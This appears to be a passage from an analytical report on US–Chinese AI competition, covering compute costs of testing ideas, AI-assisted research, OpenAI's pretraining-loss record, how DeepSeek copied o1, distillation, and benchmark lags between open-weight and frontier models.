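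Kimi Linear is more ambitious because it changes attention, the core of the Transformer. In standard attention, the model compares each word with all earlier words, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. Even so, Kimi Linear makes a known kind of model faster and cheaper to run. It could contribute to a new paradigm if processing very long texts efficiently turned out to be the way to achieve long-term memory, one of Yao's unsolved problems, but Moonshot has not shown that.

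In these examples, American companies began the paradigms that Chinese laboratories improved. Li counts only two paradigms so far, which is far too few to tell whether compute was the reason. Chen's account of o1 also suggests that one obstacle inside OpenAI was persuading colleagues to work on something new.

### When chips limit discovery

Whether a laboratory with more compute is more likely to find the next paradigm depends on how much a convincing test costs. Suppose Anthropic and Zhipu each use a tenth of their development compute, at 2025 rates, to test new ideas. Anthropic would then have $410 million a year for tests and Zhipu about $37 million. Suppose also that each laboratory's researchers think of 100 ideas a year worth testing, and that every idea has the same small chance of leading to a new paradigm. The tenth and the 100 ideas are invented figures.

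| Cost of one test | Ideas Anthropic can test | Ideas Zhipu can test | Anthropic's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 100 | 100 | none |
| $3 million | 100 | 12 | 8 to 1 |
| $30 million | 14 | 1 | 11 to 1 |

If testing an idea costs $300,000, a little less than the reported experiments on DeepSeek's attention method would cost, Anthropic and Zhipu can both test every idea they have. Zhipu would then benefit from bolder researchers but not from more chips. If a test costs $30 million, Anthropic's advantage in finding the new paradigm is nearly as large as its advantage in compute.

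Barnett's figures put most published ideas in the first row, but Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect some of the most valuable ones in the lower rows. A laboratory can use less compute by testing everything in small models and enlarging only the best, as Lin's team did with its model of 1.8 billion parameters. But it may then discard an idea whose benefit would have appeared in a larger model. A team with ten times as many chips can test more of the doubtful ideas again at a larger scale.

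The calculation also assumes that researchers are free to test what they like, which the reported rationing of computing credits at OpenAI makes doubtful.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems that do research could make compute more valuable by removing the limit on ideas. If they could produce unlimited ideas as good as the researchers' own, Anthropic could run about 1,370 of the $300,000 tests in a year and Zhipu about 120. Anthropic would have an 11 to 1 advantage even in cheap tests, where it had none when people had to supply the ideas. The systems also run on chips, so a laboratory with more compute could run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

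They are not yet that capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that its systems had reached the level of a "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. If so, the systems mostly help test ideas, and choosing the problem, which Yao thought was China's weakness, is still up to people.

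Estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity vary. METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of about four times, from Anthropic's documentation for its model Mythos Preview, and about two times, from METR's own research. Both sources advise great caution. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses another Anthropic figure, that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI, to infer that individual researchers were more than twice as productive. Writing code is only one part of research, so productivity need not rise as much as code output.

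None of these figures measures how far extra research labour can replace experiments. Economists would call this the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If the elasticity is high, a laboratory short of chips could have AI systems analyse old results more carefully, design smaller tests and stop hopeless ones sooner. Barnett expects researchers to do much the same if compute becomes scarce. If the elasticity is low, ten times as many researchers would mostly wait for chips.

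The limited evidence points weakly towards the low end. OpenAI reports that its researchers run more experiments now that they use coding agents. This suggests the agents have so far increased the demand for compute, although a company with plenty of chips has little reason to economise. Careful thought also cannot fully replace large tests of methods that work only at scale. METR notes that agents may solve textbook problems in AI training without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading laboratories use.

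Small laboratories can also benefit from AI agents. By April 2026, METR had counted four recent contributions by agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, which needs only eight H100s, though some of the ideas may have been in the agents' training data. Chinese laboratories use AI this way too, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.8-Max. But if everyone has such agents, the laboratory that can run more of them still has an advantage.

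### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that could be an early sign of AI speeding up research. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to data from the 13 models and let the fit determine where one ended and the other began. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

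The record shows that OpenAI's pretraining improved suddenly, but not why. Larger training runs, better data, better algorithms and AI systems doing research could each have lowered the loss, and outsiders can't tell from the losses alone how much each contributed. They would need to know at least how much compute and what data went into each model.

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used chips it already had for several larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. This ordinary explanation fits the timing well. If it is right, the apparent change in the speed of research is partly a backlog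 clearing.

The dates also suggest that research by AI did not cause the initial break. Large training runs usually take three or four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites, so the methods behind a model released in February or March 2026 must date mostly from 2025. OpenAI's agents reached the level of a research intern only in September 2026. They could have contributed more to the later models, and Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

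There are doubts about the measurement too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI concedes the sample of code is small. The post calls an artefact unlikely, but adds that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable.

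That last observation limits what the record can show about new paradigms. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so the arrival of reasoning models, the one clear change of paradigm in these years, barely appears in the record. The fast fall in loss in 2026 is progress in pretraining, the oldest paradigm, which Tang had expected to give diminishing returns. If gw is right, that progress took a large stock of chips as well as new ideas, so it is better evidence that compute helps a laboratory exploit a paradigm than that compute helps it find one.

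## Whether the country that finds a paradigm first keeps the lead

American laboratories began both of the paradigms Li Guangmi counted, and Chinese ones have followed some months behind. Premise 5, that whoever finds a paradigm goes on to lead, has so far held for the two countries, though the American lead is small. The premise has held less well for companies. Li credited OpenAI with driving both paradigms. Anthropic released its first reasoning model five weeks after DeepSeek's R1 but still set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

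### Why following is easier than finding

Yao was optimistic about China partly because of electric cars. Tesla made them desirable years before Chinese companies did, but in 2025 BYD of Shenzhen sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

The general argument is that knowing a method works removes most of the search. Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas for making models reason, only one of them works, and each costs $10 million to test. On average it will need 10 or 11 tests, costing about $105 million. A follower that hears which idea worked pays $10 million. Even a follower that hears only that something worked can justify continuing after 15 failures. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after Roger Bannister first did it.

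Final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's development spending in 2024, so a follower that learned everything else for free could in principle get the same result for about a tenth of the money. Epoch AI describes laboratories with around a tenth of the frontier's compute as "compute-poor". Perfect copying would roughly cancel that disadvantage.

The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, though, because BYD was already making batteries, the most expensive component, before it made cars. In AI the most expensive component is the advanced chip, which Chinese companies are short of.

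### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released the first versions of o1 on 12 September 2024. The press had reported on its reasoning project, then known as Q*, as early as November 2023, so OpenAI had probably known for some time that the approach was promising.

Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning worked at large scale. Its charts showed scores rising steadily with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the training procedure, the data or the size of the model. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, so rivals could not simply collect the full reasoning and train on it.

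DeepSeek had to work out the rest, and its paper on R1 describes two methods that did not work well enough. One graded each step of the model's reasoning, and the other had the model search through a tree of possible steps, as game-playing programs do. The team succeeded with a simpler method, reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. A first version learned to reason this way without any worked examples, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. The team fixed this by first training the model on a small set of readable examples.

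DeepSeek showed a preview in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement. It was well prepared, having published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used, in February 2024 and already begun building V3, the model underneath R1. An unprepared laboratory would probably have taken longer.

By then OpenAI had moved on. The table gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scores come from two versions of Epoch AI's data, which differ by less than a point.

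| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | 137 |
| o1, full version (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 143 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | 139 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 25 July 2025 | 145 |

DeepSeek's R1 scored between the small early version of OpenAI's o1 and the full one. OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 came out. DeepSeek's May 2025 update was still slightly below the full o1, and Alibaba's model passed the full o1 in July, seven months after o1's full release. So DeepSeek copied the method in about four months, but Chinese laboratories took longer to match o1's performance.

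### How methods spread

DeepSeek learned from a public announcement and its own experiments. Labs also learn methods through papers, new staff, open weights and distillation, and US labs learn from Chinese labs in some of these ways.

Incomplete papers can still be useful. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

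Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, especially about which approaches failed. Yao, for example, moved from OpenAI to Tencent. But most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so the United States probably gains more knowledge this way than it loses.

A laboratory that publishes a model's weights gives rivals the finished model and its design, though usually not the training data. Chinese laboratories release the weights of their best models far more often than American ones do, so this practice mostly helps Americans. If a Chinese laboratory found the next paradigm and published it as openly as DeepSeek published R1, American laboratories could start testing it at once, on many more chips. China's lead might then be even shorter than the one the United States gained from o1.

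#### Distillation

Distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on a stronger one's answers, copies abilities more than the method behind them.

Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, has accused all three of distilling Claude. It attributed the most exchanges to MiniMax, more than 13 million. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. The evidence of distillation at Zhipu is much weaker. Denain and Wu mention a test in which its GLM-5 model often identified itself as Claude, but the model could also have picked this up from AI-written text on the web.

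How much a model can learn from a stronger one through distillation depends on its own size. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from R1, scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 percent. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a laboratory get near the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less. It also doubts that distillation alone can produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task, since that usually takes reinforcement learning in which the model learns from its own mistakes.

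MiniMax allegedly collected the most answers from Claude, but Moonshot and Zhipu had better models in 2026. This also suggests that Claude's answers alone were not enough to build the best Chinese model.

### What followers still have to pay for

Epoch AI's main reply to the case for fast followers is that followers still pay for experiments. Denain and Wu's figures give a rough measure of how much copying saves. For every dollar of final training, OpenAI spent about $10 on development in total, Zhipu about $8 and MiniMax a little over $4. If copying explains the whole difference, it saved Zhipu a fifth and MiniMax more than half, well short of the 90 percent that perfect copying would save. The estimates are uncertain enough that Zhipu may have saved nothing.

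Copying also takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

Leading laboratories can also copy their rivals. Large American laboratories still read the academic literature, and they can all use DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and simplifying reinforcement learning. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably couldn't make up the whole difference, and that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

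### The gap in late 2026

The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed on most public measures since the summit. Epoch AI found in January that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It was wider than average when Lin spoke, because the best Chinese models in Epoch's table scored about 145, a level that o3 had passed almost nine months earlier.

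In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each important open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

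Tests of hacking ability give longer lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a similar index at Epoch AI. AISI's later test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that Moonshot's October model performed about as well as an American model from June, and judged that the gap had broadly held since the summer.

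| Measure | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best Chinese model (Epoch AI) | January 2026 | almost 9 months |
| General ability, open-weight models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
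| Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AISI) | late 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

Most of these measures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison still gives a good idea of the national gap, and a stronger closed Chinese model would only make that gap smaller. The fall from nine months to three is less certain than it looks in the table, because the two figures come from different indexes. But Raschka's series uses one index throughout, and its gap also shrinks, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

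These results don't support Tang's worry in January that the gap might be widening, at least for models the public can use.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, Gordon (2026) reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for at least another six months. Moonshot's own benchmarks put K3 in the top three in the world, and one independent ranking, by Arena.AI, put it first.

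A week later, the British and American governments published a much less flattering result. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder, the test uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent.

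The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. That is plausible, since American companies train their models to refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on those models' answers would have had few good examples of hacking to learn from. Moonshot may also have focused on the abilities its customers pay for.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did better three months later. Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its main index, above three American flagships at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic released the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 within three weeks.

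### Why benchmark lags can misstate the gap

Kimi K3 could rank first on one test and score less than half as well as its rivals on another because a general index reflects what its designers chose to include. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks distilled models may be especially likely to do better on those than on other tests. Both problems would make Chinese models look closer to US models than they are.

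Old benchmarks can also hide a gap, because a test can't separate models that all score near the maximum. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of tests for every generation of models. They also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. If so, benchmarks may have understated how much Chinese models improved between 2025 and 2026.

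The size of the lag also depends on how analysts measure it. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can count from the release of the American model that scored just above the Chinese one, count from the release of the one just below, or draw smooth lines through both countries' scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, was five months behind by the first method and more than six by the second. Raschka uses the first, which gives the shorter lag.

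Percentages are a poor measure of the lead because a small gap can represent months of progress. Caixin Global (2026) summarised Stanford's AI Index as finding near parity, with a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. But on Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored only 4 percent below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, and that difference amounted to about five months of progress.

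All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. This applies in both countries, but American companies have more compute to run large models that earn no money.

### What would make the next paradigm harder to copy

The value of a lead depends on how long rivals take to copy the method. Epoch AI found that, after the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. A rival without the method would have fallen behind by about 8 points a year. DeepSeek took 130 days to copy it, which would have put it about 3 points behind. A two-year delay would have put it 16 points behind, roughly the gap between o1 and GPT-5.5.

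OpenAI probably gained little time by keeping its training procedure secret, because the announcement showed everyone where to look. A laboratory could keep its lead longer by using a new method only internally and not announcing it, because rivals would not learn that the method worked and would have no outputs to distill. But it would give up revenue, which is a serious loss for a company that depends on sales to pay for chips. A company is more likely to sell an older or weaker model and keep the best one for its own researchers. Rivals would then be further behind than the released models suggest.

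Governments can restrict access too. Gordon reports that US officials briefly cut off foreign nationals and some users outside the United States from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Days later, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and presented it as a model nobody could withdraw, so restrictions may also send customers to Chinese competitors.

#### A method that takes vast compute to run

Reasoning models were fairly easy to copy partly because a laboratory could train and run one on a moderate number of chips. The next method might be harder to copy if it needs more chips, for example to run thousands of agents working together for days or to retrain a separate model for every user.

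In that case a rival could fully understand the method but still be unable to use it widely. Moonshot already has a mild form of this problem. Bajarin (2026) reports in *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* that after Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot neared the limit of its servers and stopped taking new subscribers while it added capacity. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the newer model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of about 38 H100s.

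Chinese-made chips could ease this constraint. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model, LongCat-2.0, entirely on Chinese processors. According to Gordon, the model performed as well as OpenAI and Anthropic models from about five months earlier. But training one such model takes far fewer chips than running a method that needs a lot of compute for millions of people, so the American advantage in total compute would matter more for that kind of method than it did for o1.

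#### AI research that speeds itself up

If AI systems begin to do much of the research and progress speeds up, a constant lag in months would become a growing gap in ability. The gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the leader's rate of improvement. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a three-month lag is a gap of about 3.5 points. If progress became three times as fast and the lag stayed the same, the gap would be about 10.5 points.

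AI models that do research could shorten or lengthen the lag. A follower three months behind also has such models, though slightly worse ones, and they could help it copy faster. Chinese laboratories can also download and use each other's models. The leader's advantage would come from running more copies of a better model, and perhaps from keeping that model private. Epoch AI thinks that this advantage could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stopped growing, but that the effect in April 2026 was noticeable at most.

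Premise 5 would be most clearly true if a laboratory found a way for AI to improve itself and had the chips to use it. By the time a rival had copied the first method, that laboratory could be several methods ahead.

### Discovery, deployment and use

A country can be first to discover a method, first to offer it to the public or first in the number of people using it. These leads have already gone to different companies within the United States, where Google's researchers invented the Transformer but OpenAI made language models a mass product with ChatGPT. OpenAI was first both to develop reasoning models and to sell them, and DeepSeek then made the method available to anyone with enough chips.

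Use depends heavily on price. Gordon reports that in one week in July 2026, Chinese models processed 57 percent of the tokens that American companies bought through the marketplace OpenRouter. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Claude Fable and $15 from Kimi K3. The 57 percent figure overstates China's share of the whole market, since most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. The Chinese companies are far behind in revenue.

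Wide use of a Chinese model doesn't necessarily make a Chinese company the leader, because an American company can supply the chips and take the customer's payment. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, about twice what OpenAI's service for developers was processing at the end of March. Airbnb told Fortune that it uses Chinese models through approved providers based in the United States.
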